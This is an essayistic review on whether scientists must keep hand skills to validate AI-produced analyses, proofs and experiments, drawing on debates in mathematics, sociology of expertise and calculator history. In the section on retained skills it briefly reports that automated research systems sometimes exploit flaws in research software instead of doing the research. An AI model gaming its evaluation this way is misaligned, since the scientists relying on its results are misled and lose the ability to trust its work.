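# Whether scientists must keep their unassisted skills in order to check AI

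## The dispute and its terms

Scientists check one another's work, and until recently the person who checked a calculation, computer program, data analysis or proof could usually have produced one too. Artificial intelligence (AI) now produces a growing share of all four, and scientists disagree about whether people must stay able to do this work without it. Some say they must, because the skill protects against machine error and a slow loss of understanding. Others say that scientists have always moved on to higher-level skills as tools improved, as they did when the calculator replaced the slide rule, and that keeping up an old skill takes time away from a more useful one. The argument intensified in 2026, especially in mathematics, though it concerns the laboratory sciences at least as much.

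As of late 2026, AI is used in most stages of research, but unevenly. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists systems that predict structures, propose molecules, write code, read papers and select experiments, but adds that most still automate a single task. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) reports that physicists routinely use machine learning for pattern recognition, such as searching for anomalies in particle-physics data. The most advanced systems are groups of AI agents that run a whole research workflow. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect such systems to push the cost of a new hypothesis towards zero, making testing the bottleneck. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.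 There is also evidence that agents reason unreliably. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs' records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%, though newer models may do better.

### One analysis, and the words for what can go wrong with it

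In an invented case, a plant scientist wants to know whether a fertiliser makes leaves greener. She treats ten plants, leaves ten untreated, and measures twenty leaves on each plant, for 400 readings in all. She gives the data to an AI system and gets back a tidy report that the treated leaves are greener and that the difference is four times its standard error, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The code runs without errors or warnings.

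The report is wrong all the same, because the analysis treated 400 leaves as independent when there were only twenty independent plants. Leaves on one plant resemble each other. If each plant supplies $m$ leaves, and two leaves on the same plant have correlation $\rho$, the variance of a group's average exceeds the reported figure by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With twenty leaves and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5. The true standard error is about 3.2 times the reported one, so the difference shrinks from four standard errors to about 1.2. Two groups of plants that did not differ would show a gap at least that large more than one time in five.

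A scientist's *unassisted skill* is her ability to do such an analysis without AI, whether or not she normally does it that way. *Validation* means establishing that a result is correct and means what its author says it means. Rerunning the code is poor validation here, since it would reproduce the mistake. Even if the standard error were correct, the result might not mean what its author says, because the instrument may respond to a leaf's gloss as well as its colour.

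A skill is *load-bearing* if its loss would let more errors through, given all the other checks in place. Suppose an institute produces 100 faulty analyses a year, of which the other checks (colleagues, reviewers, software) catch 70 and scientists with the skill catch 40. If those 40 are all among the 70, the skill stops no additional errors, and 30 get through with or without it. If instead the skill is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the other checks would, it stops 12 of the remaining 30, and losing it raises the number that get through from 18 to 30. So a skill can be real and hard to acquire without being load-bearing. It can also become load-bearing as soon as someone removes one of the other checks.

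A second AI system could serve as one of those other checks. It is more useful if it is an *independent check*, one whose mistakes are not correlated with those of the process it checks. If the first system counts leaves instead of plants, a second system that does the same will not catch the error.

*Deskilling* is the decline of a skill a person once had, because a tool now does the work. If the plant scientist could fit the right model by hand in 2020 and no longer can, she has been deskilled. Her student never learned how, so he has lost no skill, and a refresher course would not help him. Writers on AI often use "deskilling" for both cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, warns of de-skilling "especially among junior researchers", and Bisht and colleagues use the term in the same way, although much of their concern is about skills that juniors would never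 form.

An *upward shift of skill* happens when a higher-level skill replaces a lower-level one, such as choosing the right calculation instead of carrying it out. If the plant scientist could not fit a model, she could still find the error in a minute by asking the AI system what the analysis treated as the independent unit. Someone who favours the upward shift would conclude that she did not need the fitting skill, while someone who favours retention would ask how she learned to pose that question and whether she first had to practise fitting models.

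### Three jobs for a retained skill

People defend unassisted skill for three different jobs, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

The leaf example illustrates the job of catching errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) documents, with anecdotes from several sciences, a hazard specific to automated research. A system may exploit a flaw in the research software because that is easier than doing the research. Catching errors therefore includes telling such exploits from breakthroughs, and someone has to do it.

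Scientists may also have to continue or redo work after an AI tool fails, which is a different task from checking its results. The company behind the tool may withdraw it, or someone may discover that it mishandled every trial of a certain design for two years. Continuing or redoing the work starts only after the failure and does not require a skilled person to check every result. A reserve of people who still have the skills, together with good records, might be enough.

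Another reason for scientists to keep their unassisted skills is understanding. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) presents the physics doctorate as a way for students to understand the world with their own minds. It argues that they must do the work themselves to gain this understanding, so working by hand is sometimes better even when automation is possible. This reason would hold even if AI made no errors, so measurements of AI error rates can neither support nor refute it. However, *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) connects understanding to error, warning that if nobody comprehends a theory, scientists may not know when it fails.

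How many people need a skill, and which people, also depends on what the skill is for. Catching errors requires someone competent near each result that matters. Understanding requires less. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), which defends human understanding as a principle for science, requires only that the community can still examine and contest what it relies on, not that every scientist understand everything. The two sides of the dispute may therefore each be right about a different use of the skill. With better checks, hand calculation could become useless for catching errors but remain the best way to teach a student what a standard error is. It could also remain useful for catching errors but no longer be the best way to teach.

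### The case for keeping the skills

Bisht and colleagues, most of them at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, make the strongest argument for retention. Their argument rests on tacit knowledge, the part of expertise that people acquire by doing and cannot fully put into words. Experienced researchers notice that a result looks too clean or a curve has the wrong shape, and often cannot explain how they noticed. Journals do not print this knowledge, so AI systems that learn from the published literature do not acquire it.

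Their running example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid electrolyte in a battery. Suppose a simulation predicts that a candidate conducts lithium ions very well. Before making the material, a competent researcher asks whether the prediction is an artefact of the assumed forces between atoms, whether the simulation overstates the material's conductivity by leaving out the boundaries between its crystal grains, and whether an unwanted second compound will form during heating. If the sample then performs badly, she has to interpret an electrical measurement that combines the contributions of the bulk material, the grain boundaries and the electrode contacts without identifying which is which.

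Bisht and colleagues therefore conclude that humans must have the tacit knowledge to judge an AI system's unexpected proposals, or they will end up treating the system as an oracle. If science handed all its research tasks to machines, it would eventually stop producing people with that knowledge. They propose a modest remedy: research training should have students run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model has already predicted the outcome, just as schools kept teaching arithmetic after the calculator arrived.

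*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* gives a reason to think that losing skills to AI differs from earlier losses of skill. Older tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results. AI can perform the whole research cycle, including the checking and criticism that people would otherwise use to find its mistakes. It can also displace human understanding, so that no person has it any longer.

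The argument is plausible, and its evidence is thinner than its confidence. Bisht and colleagues call their own discussion of the scientific community, deskilling included, speculative. They show that researchers perform many subtle checks, but not that researchers without hands-on experience would miss the errors. One of the studies they cite even cuts slightly against them: a model that had learned from a laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses beat experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds of one family. Some of what chemists carry in their heads can evidently go into a data file. (Predicting reaction conditions is not the same as judging a surprise, so the damage is limited.)

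Their argument against using a second AI to do the checking has a similar gap. They asked twelve leading models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on recent papers. In materials science, proposals from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated proposals from one model (0.64 against 0.72 on their similarity measure). They infer that a panel of AI reviewers would be less diverse than a human one. They may well be right, but the experiment measured the similarity of ideas, and models that propose the same ideas may still overlook different errors.

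### The case for moving up

King, who works at Cambridge and Chalmers, takes the other view. His Robot Scientist project built two early automated laboratories, Adam and Eve. He compares AI to the transistor, which is in every modern instrument but which an experimenter need not understand. He adds the condition that scientists must know how to verify what the machines produce.

Experimenters have good grounds for trusting an electronic balance even if they don't understand its circuits, because they can test it with a known weight. They came to need skill in calibrating balances rather than building them, and weighing got better. Theory has changed in a similar way. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) recounts that understanding a system in astronomy once required an analytic solution, meaning a formula worked out with pencil and paper, but that astronomers now accept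 simulations as a legitimate part of what they know. The paper adopts a notion of "pragmatic understanding", which is the skill to use one's knowledge, tools and standards of evaluation to reach scientific aims reliably. On that definition, scientists who use AI well lose no understanding by being unable to do its work themselves.

The plant scientist could calibrate her AI system as she would a balance, by inventing data in which the fertiliser does nothing, submitting such data a thousand times, and counting how often the system reports an effect. She could do this without being able to fit the model herself. But if she generates 400 unrelated leaves, the faulty analysis will pass the test. It will fail only if she knows to make leaves on the same plant resemble each other, which is what the analysis overlooked. Calibration therefore still requires skill, and the central disagreement is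 over how much of the skill needed to fit the model is also needed to design the test.

The transistor also differs from an AI analysis in that device engineers understand it, even if the experimenter does not, and its function hardly varies from one instrument to the next. An AI system produces a new analysis for every dataset, possibly one that no person has examined. King would probably accept much of this. He warns that AI scientists could "automate error", and he counts tacit experimental understanding among the areas where humans remain superior. Tomašev and colleagues expect scientists to move from carrying out research to overseeing it, but they also note that oversight requires experts trained by first-hand work. So the more careful advocates of this shift already accept that somebody must be able to check the AI's work, but they have not yet shown how future checkers will learn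 to do it.

### The quarrel in mathematics

This dispute has become surprisingly heated in mathematics. If errors were the only concern, mathematicians should be less worried than chemists, because a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language) can accept or reject a proof within seconds, whereas a synthesis attempt may take months. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument about autonomy for this reason.

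The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026, came out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It warns that AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. It adds that formal proofs do not remove the difficulty, since someone must still confirm that the encoded statement matches the one mathematicians have in mind. Scientific American reported that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet. The declaration also warns that a broader grasp of the field "may be permanently lost". Much of the rest concerns citation, copyright, publicity by press release, the influence of technology companies and the military use of their products.

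The declaration does not recommend that mathematicians keep working without AI, although it does recommend that they consider whether to use particular tools at all. Its most relevant recommendation makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of whatever they publish. This rule assigns blame for errors, but it assumes that authors can check a machine's argument and does not specify which skills they need to do so. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who welcomed the declaration, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text.

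The second declaration was angrier. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to add their names, and more than 7,000 did within a week. In part, the medallists object to the companies' conduct. They object that companies use famous problems as benchmarks for their models and, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), that companies rush out solutions without taking time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, which raises questions of credit and plagiarism. In an ongoing dispute behind this complaint, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and a colleague had spent months developing; OpenAI denied any access to their work, according to The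 Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Terence Tao's shift from public optimism about AI to alarm also seems to have much to do with the companies. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, quotes him on their race to build powerful systems regardless of the value to society.

These grievances would remain even if every mathematician kept every skill, and a company could cite scrupulously and publish slowly without resolving the question of skill.

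The medallists make two points on that question. The first is that teachers set problems so that students develop the abilities research requires, and the answer is often of no interest. The Romanian translation in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* includes the capacity to form new questions and ideas in the purpose of training. The second is that mathematicians lecture on a proof, argue over it and simplify it until graduate students can learn it, and the medallists fear that a flood of results will disrupt this process. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares the difference to that between climbing Everest and being dropped on the summit, in Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. These concerns are mainly about understanding and where the next generation of mathematicians will come from, with machine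 error playing a small part.

Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign and explained why in a post of 17 September that also appeared on Tao's blog. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his attempt, at about the age of eleven, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He worked out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences of those differences, and found a general pattern by staring at the numbers. He never found a proof, but he writes that he learned a lot from trying. His story illustrates the medallists' point about training well, so his refusal to sign should not be read as opposition to unassisted skill.

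Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, argues against such a requirement. His reply, one of two in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but denies that understanding has a fixed standard. He notes that geometric construction gave way to symbolic calculation, followed by numerical algorithms, computer-assisted proofs and arguments thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians already routinely use theorems they have not digested, he argues, so building on formally verified machine proofs would only extend the habit. He adds that finding one's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and that nobody pities the people without expertise who now rely on satellite navigation to do it. He dismisses the alternative as "nostalgia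 for approaching problems with our unassisted minds".

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote the other reply, which is mostly not about skill. Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results and asks why, in that case, universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.

Nguyen is right that standards of understanding have changed, and his history is a problem for anyone who treats today's standard as the natural one. It helps less with the other two jobs. Satellite navigation works only while there is a signal, and formal verification covers only what someone has formalised correctly. Computer-assisted proofs also support his case less than he suggests. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* notes that mathematicians came to accept one such proof partly because humans had designed its strategy and could understand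 the program that checked the cases, and a proof by AI may come with no strategy that any human understands. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what the machines produce. The mathematicians he has in mind learned their trade by solving problems themselves, and he does not explain how their successors will learn it.

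## Theory: does checking a result take the skill to produce it?

### Where checking is easier than producing

Someone factoring 8,051 by hand can divide it by 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and will succeed on the twenty-second try, at 83. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, which a child who has never heard of factorisation can do. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors is so much harder than confirming them that much of the encryption on the internet depends on the difference.

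The plant scientist testing the fertiliser has a harder result to check. Suppose she repeats her experiment with more plants, the AI system counts plants instead of leaves, and the effect is large. But her treated plants stood nearer the window. Light is then a *confounder*, something that affects the outcome and also differs between the groups. Her data file has no column for light, so she could read every line of code and redo every sum without finding a fault. To find it, somebody has to ask where the plants stood, and people who know how greenhouse experiments go wrong are the most likely to ask.

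The factorisation is easy to check because it has an explicit standard (the product must be 8,051), its one step is visible, and a wrong factor changes the product. The steps of the greenhouse analysis are also visible, but no rule lists everything that might have differed between the two groups, and the data contained no sign of the omission.

A result can lack one of these features and still be fairly easy to check. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) imagine a cure for cancer that no human can explain but that trials in animals and people confirm. Nobody can follow the steps, but the standard is explicit and a useless drug would show up in the death rates. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Checking such a cure requires the skills of people who run clinical trials, where a confounder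 is as easy to overlook as in a greenhouse, but not the skills of people who design drugs.

Hidden steps matter more when no outside test of the result exists. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that someone who hands a data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used and which files it opened. A log can record this, but only a reader who knows which methods would have been wrong can use it.

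Errors that leave no trace are probably the worst problem. Stevance (2026), in *Computers can help us to do science, but they can't understand it for us*, describes a survey that photographs the sky night after night and uses software to pick out new points of light, such as exploding stars. She estimates that comparing one night's pictures by eye would take her a year. An astronomer can look at a false candidate and reject it, but if the software misses a real explosion, nobody finds out unless someone searches a sample of the rejected images.

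People also skip easy checks. Stevance mentions more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Probably nobody looked them up. A loss of skill can't explain these errors, because looking up a citation takes a minute and hardly any scientific skill.

When a result has no explicit standard, doesn't show its steps and leaves no trace of its errors, scientists usually check it by doing the work again by another route and comparing the two answers. Checking the result then takes the skill to produce it. How common such cases are in science is an open and urgent question. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

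### Judging a field without being able to do its work

Some people can discuss and judge a field's work without being able to do it. The Cardiff sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who have studied this ability for more than twenty years, call it *interactional expertise*. People acquire it by talking at length with those who have *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) trace the idea to a dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that a computer would need a body to have humanlike intelligence. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman severely disabled from birth who had become entirely fluent through conversation.

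Collins's best example is his own time among physicists searching for gravitational waves. He first interviewed them in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about a decade going to nearly every conference they held. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) admits that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He thought he could still make reasonable technical judgements, as peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often have to.

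To test his understanding of gravitational-wave physics, the sociologist Collins answered seven technical questions set by a physicist in the field. Another gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, and both replied by email. Nine more physicists from the field then read the two sets of answers with the names removed, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *Nature* reported this in 2006 as a sociologist fooling the judges, but Collins insists that it was a demonstration of understanding, not a hoax.

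The result is striking, but it comes from one unusually dedicated man answering seven questions. It also shows only that he could give convincing answers, not that he could spot bad ones. A rerun in 2015 is better evidence about checking, because Collins also marked answers. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers received the answers in random order and gave each one 1 to 4 points, so each participant could score at most 32.

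| Who answered | Marks from 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers or astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

Collins, who could not have done any of the physicists' work, gave marks that separated the physicists from the astronomers by ten points. Marks from the physicists' own colleagues separated the two groups by eight. The two social scientists who were new to the subject gave everyone much the same mark. Collins later asked two physicists from another university, one in optics and one in particle physics, to mark the answers. One separated the specialists from everyone else but placed Collins among the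 outsiders, and the other's marks were close to random. So in this small test, Collins, who had no physics degree but long immersion in the field, was better at recognizing wrong answers than the two physicists from outside it.

That is about the best theoretical evidence there could be for the upward shift of skill. But Collins took years to acquire his interactional expertise, so it isn't something a scientist would pick up on the side while supervising an AI system.

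This knowledge also goes out of date. By 2015 Collins had been going to about one meeting a year. One of the questions asked what noise a detector avoids by being underground, and he marked the physicists' answers down because he was sure they were wrong. He thought the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors, and that even a shallow site would avoid it. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but the field had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground matter far more and that avoiding them means going much deeper. His outdated knowledge therefore led him to mark down correct answers, which is a different failure in a checker from accepting wrong ones.

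Collins could repair this with some inquiries, but he was more troubled that he no longer knew whom to take seriously in much of the community. This knowledge is part of expertise, and Collins reports that it takes years to rebuild. Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, had claimed to detect gravitational waves, and his colleagues had long since rejected those claims when he published a paper in 1996 linking his signals to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. Nearly twenty years later, the same paper still passed the automated screening of the main physics preprint server, because nothing in the text showed that it shouldn't be taken seriously. AI makes the difficulty worse for everyone, because a model's sound and bad papers all come from the same source, so specialists can't judge them by the author's reputation as they can with human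 authors.

### If nobody can do the work any more

When Collins didn't know enough, he could still ask physicists. The harder case is a field in which AI does everything and the only people left can talk about the work but not do it.

Collins's own theory implies that their expertise would not last. He argues that one person can learn everything about tennis, including its practical nuances, by talking to tennis players, but that these conversations would not exist unless some people could play. Individuals can do without the practice because others in the group have it. He has evidence for the claim about individuals. In similar tests, blind people pretend to be sighted much better than sighted people pretend to be blind, presumably because blind people spend their lives among people who talk about what they see. There is no comparable evidence for the claim about groups, since getting it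 would require studying a community that had lost its practitioners. The claim is still plausible, and it fits Michael Polanyi's remark that an art which goes unused for a generation is lost.

If AI systems run the experiments and can talk about them fluently, a young scientist might learn the field from them instead of from practitioners, as Collins learned it from physicists. The theory does not rule this out. But she would be learning to judge the systems' work from the systems themselves, and would probably share their errors.

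The theory does not require most scientists to keep the skill. A small community of practitioners might maintain a field's language for a much larger number of people who only supervise. But it would have to be the right community. According to a review of Collins and Evans's book in American Scientist, their picture of expertise works well where a problem clearly belongs to one specialty and less well where several compete. For example, the search for a battery material draws on simulation, synthesis and electrical measurement, and someone fluent in one of these may be an outsider in the others.

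### Relying on what one cannot check

Scientists stopped checking everything themselves long ago, as the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors that measured the lifetime of certain particles. No single author could have done the whole experiment, and some would not have known how a given number in their own paper was obtained.

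Suppose Ann has good reason to think that Ben has good reasons for a claim, but she lacks the training to follow them. Hardwig argues, roughly, that her trust in Ben can give her a good reason to believe the claim. If it couldn't, most scientists, including those 99 authors, would have no good reason for most of what they believe. Hardwig also holds that it can be irrational for Ann to think the matter through for herself, because her judgement would be worse than Ben's.

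If Ben is an AI system, the argument seems to permit scientists to rely on results they could not have produced and cannot check. The standard reply is that such trust is only as good as somebody's ability to check the results, and Hardwig largely agreed. He held that a chain of people who take one another's word for something must end with someone who has the evidence. The physicists' paper meets that condition because each number in it had an author who could defend it, though no one author could defend them all.

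The chain may not have to end with a person. Scientists could trust an AI system, like the electronic balance, because it has a record of passing tests. If auditors pick 60 of its analyses at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. An institute could run such an audit with very few skilled people.

However, the calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error they come across. If they notice only 70% of errors, the limit rises only from 5% to about 7%. But if they never notice confounders, the audit sets no limit on the number of analyses that contain one. A record can also go out of date. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, points out that the outputs of commercial language models vary unpredictably as engineers adjust the models behind the scenes, so the system the auditors tested in March may not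 be the one in use in June.

### Two checkers who miss the same things

Much of the case for keeping people who can do the work comes down to whether their mistakes differ from the machine's. Suppose two checkers each miss a share $p$ of errors, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.3$, two independent checkers ($\rho = 0$) jointly miss 9% of errors. With a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 300 in either case. An independent second checker catches 210 of those, while a correlated one catches 105. The correlation therefore halves the benefit of the second check, even though the second checker's own miss rate is still 30%.

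A much weaker checker can be just as useful if its misses are independent of the first checker's. Someone who misses 65% of errors in this way also brings the joint miss rate to 19.5% (0.3 × 0.65). A scientist who catches only 35% of errors might therefore be worth as much as a second AI system that catches 70%. Comparing only how many errors humans and machines each find would not show this.

Adding more checkers also helps little when they share a blind spot. If about 18% of errors lie in that blind spot and each checker independently misses 15% of the rest, the correlation between any two checkers' misses is about 0.5. Three such checkers would let through about 179 of the 1,000 errors, against 27 for three independent ones, and a hundred would still let through about 176. Researchers can measure how far the blind spots of real AI reviewers overlap.

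Two people are never perfectly independent either. Some errors are hard for everyone to see, and two students of the same supervisor have usually learned the same bad habits. But a person trained mainly on AI output may have much in common with the system she checks. If every worked example she has studied treated leaves as independent, she will see nothing odd about treating 400 leaves that way. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites recent work on language models making human expression and thought more alike. The narrower question of whether they also make scientists overlook the same errors matters more here.

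A checker's independence from an AI system probably depends less on what she trained on than on what corrected her. A student who learned from an AI system can still be corrected independently of it when her samples fail in the laboratory, but not if only the system ever marks her work. Working by hand therefore has a value largely separate from skill at it, because it exposes students to errors that the AI did not point out. This also suggests that a student could use AI heavily and stay fairly independent, as long as something other than AI determines whether she was right. The order of work matters too, because even a well-trained checker loses some independence if she reads the AI's answer before forming her own.

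The same worry applies to a whole field. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, compare the risk to that of a monoculture, land planted with a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives. They fear that AI will favour the questions and methods that suit it and replace many kinds of people with one kind of system. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett says that a group with many kinds of minds is more likely to spot a false assumption. The risk does not depend on anyone losing a skill. Messeri and Crockett say it remains even when every user is competent, because competent people can all adopt the same productive tool.

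### Illusions of understanding

A scientist who wrongly believes that she can check a result will not ask for the help she needs. Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, call such mistaken beliefs *illusions of understanding* and describe three that AI may encourage.

A scientist has an illusion of explanatory depth when she believes she understands something more deeply than she does. She may fit a model that predicts her data with 97% accuracy and conclude that she knows how the data arose. But the most accurate model can bear little relation to the real process. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a model that learned from simulated orbits to predict the movements of planets but did not recover the laws behind them.

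Scientists under an illusion of exploratory breadth think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. Under an illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although its training data and developers have given it one. Both illusions make it harder to notice that two checks are not independent, because scientists who think a tool has no point of view won't expect it to share a blind spot with another check.

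Most of the experiments behind the idea were done on ordinary people. Participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. People who look up explanations on the internet tend to mistake access to knowledge for having it, and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated what they knew. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are prone to the same mistakes. That seems likely, but specialists working in their own field have more ways to find out that they are wrong, and the effect could be quite different in size for them.

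Messeri and Crockett argue that better models would not remove the problem and might make it worse, because scientists would trust them more easily. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the weaknesses of the models of 2024. They also suggest that the risk may be low when scientists use AI for tasks within their own expertise, such as writing code they could have written themselves, given enough time. If they are right, being able to do the work unassisted protects a scientist even when she never does it that way, because she knows roughly what the work involves and where it tends to go wrong. However, they offer this as a possibility and call for research into how expertise and career stage affect the risk.

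Crockett has since denied that these worries reflect nostalgia for "some idyllic analog past", a charge close to the one Nguyen made against his fellow mathematicians. Crockett's own lab uses machine learning, but Crockett objects to handing over scientific judgement. Crockett mainly recommends building tools for specific tasks and using open models whose documentation anyone can read. These measures would make checking easier for people who already know how to do it, but Crockett does not propose that anyone practise without the tools.

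### Practice or a good explanation

People who want scientists to keep doing the work by hand often assume that nobody can understand a result without having produced something like it. Shah writes in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* that responsibility requires understanding and that "understanding requires engagement". Collins is a counterexample to the strong version of this claim, because he understood a good deal of gravitational-wave physics without having produced any. Still, a good explanation may not be enough, because people are poor judges of whether an explanation has worked. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that were simple, broad and quantitative. Such explanations, which AI systems can supply in any quantity, tend to make people feel they understand whether or not they do.

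A better test is whether someone can say what would happen if things were different. Suppose the plant scientist had measured forty leaves on each of her original plants instead of twenty. The standard error from the faulty analysis would shrink by 29%, but the true standard error would shrink by only about 1%, because more leaves from the same plants add almost no information. A student who can explain why has understood the problem, whether he learned it by fitting models or from a clear lecture.

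So practice does not seem strictly necessary for understanding, but it may still be the most reliable way to find out that one has not understood. Someone who tries to fit the model by hand gets stuck at the step she didn't follow, whereas someone who reads a fluent explanation can miss that step without noticing. Questions could expose the gap just as well, if somebody knows which ones to ask and can tell a right answer from a plausible one. Collins had that kind of help. He learned through years of conversation, and when he got something wrong, there was usually a physicist there to tell him.

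## History: what happened when tools replaced earlier skills

### One multiplication on a slide rule

People who think scientists should move on to higher-level skills often cite the calculator's replacement of the slide rule. For most of the twentieth century, engineers and scientists did their everyday multiplication on a slide rule, a ruler with a movable strip along the middle. In 1972 Hewlett-Packard released the HP-35, the first pocket calculator with scientific functions, and within a few years slide rules had almost disappeared from shops.

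The numbers on a slide rule are not evenly spaced. The distance of each number from the 1 at the left-hand end is proportional to its logarithm, and since

$$\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$$

a user can multiply two numbers by adding two lengths.

Suppose an engineer wants to multiply 37.2 by 0.0584 on a standard ten-inch slide rule. The scales run only from 1 to 10, so she ignores the decimal points and works with 3.72 and 5.84. She moves the sliding strip until the 1 at its right-hand end lines up with 3.72 on the fixed scale, finds 5.84 on the strip, and reads the number opposite. (If she used the left-hand 1, the answer would lie beyond the end of the rule. Using the right-hand 1 changes the answer only by a factor of ten.) The scale has a mark for 3.72, but she has to place 5.84 by eye, just short of the mark for 5.85. The answer falls between 2.16 and 2.18, and she judges it to be 2.17.

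She now has three digits and no decimal point. The answer might be 0.217, 2.17 or 21.7. To find out which, she rounds the problem to 40 × 0.06, which is 2.4, so the answer must be 2.17. A calculator shows 2.17248.

The calculator made most of the skills of using a slide rule unnecessary. Nobody needs to estimate a position between two marks or know which end of the slide to use, and it is hard to think of an error that goes unnoticed today because engineers have forgotten these skills.

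Rounding, by contrast, helps the engineer catch some typing errors. If she types 0.584 instead of 0.0584, the calculator displays 21.7248, which looks as authoritative as the right answer but is ten times too big. She could tell that something was wrong by comparing it with her rough figure of 2.4. The comparison would not help if she typed 32.7 for 37.2, because the result, 1.91, is only 12% too small and close enough to 2.4 to pass.

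An engineer with a slide rule had to round numbers to finish a multiplication, so she practised rounding many times a day whether or not she cared about checking. Anyone with a calculator can still round, but no longer has to. A tool can therefore weaken a skill that it does not replace, by removing the need to practise it.

The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead gave the classic defence of letting routine skills go in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He wrote that civilisation advances by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them", and that deliberate thought, like a cavalry charge, should be saved for decisive moments. However, he was writing about good algebraic notation, not machines. People who have learned to solve equations without thinking can still slow down and go through the steps when an answer looks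 odd, but people who never learned an operation cannot check a machine's answer that way.

### Calculators in the classroom

When calculators became cheap, many parents and teachers feared that children would lose the ability to do arithmetic. Education researchers tested this concern more thoroughly than anyone has yet tested the effect of AI on scientists. Brookings (2016) counts more than 120 studies that compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who studied the same mathematics without them.

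In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published the first large synthesis of research on calculators in schools. It grew out of Hembree's 1984 dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which combined 79 research reports. Because the studies used different tests, Hembree converted their results into 529 effect sizes, each the difference in average score between pupils who used calculators and pupils who didn't, divided by the spread of the scores. When teachers added calculators to traditional lessons, pupils of average ability got better at working with paper and pencil, in both exercises and problem solving. Strong and weak pupils neither gained nor lost. In Grade 4, however, when American children are nine or ten, sustained use of calculators seemed to damage basic skills.

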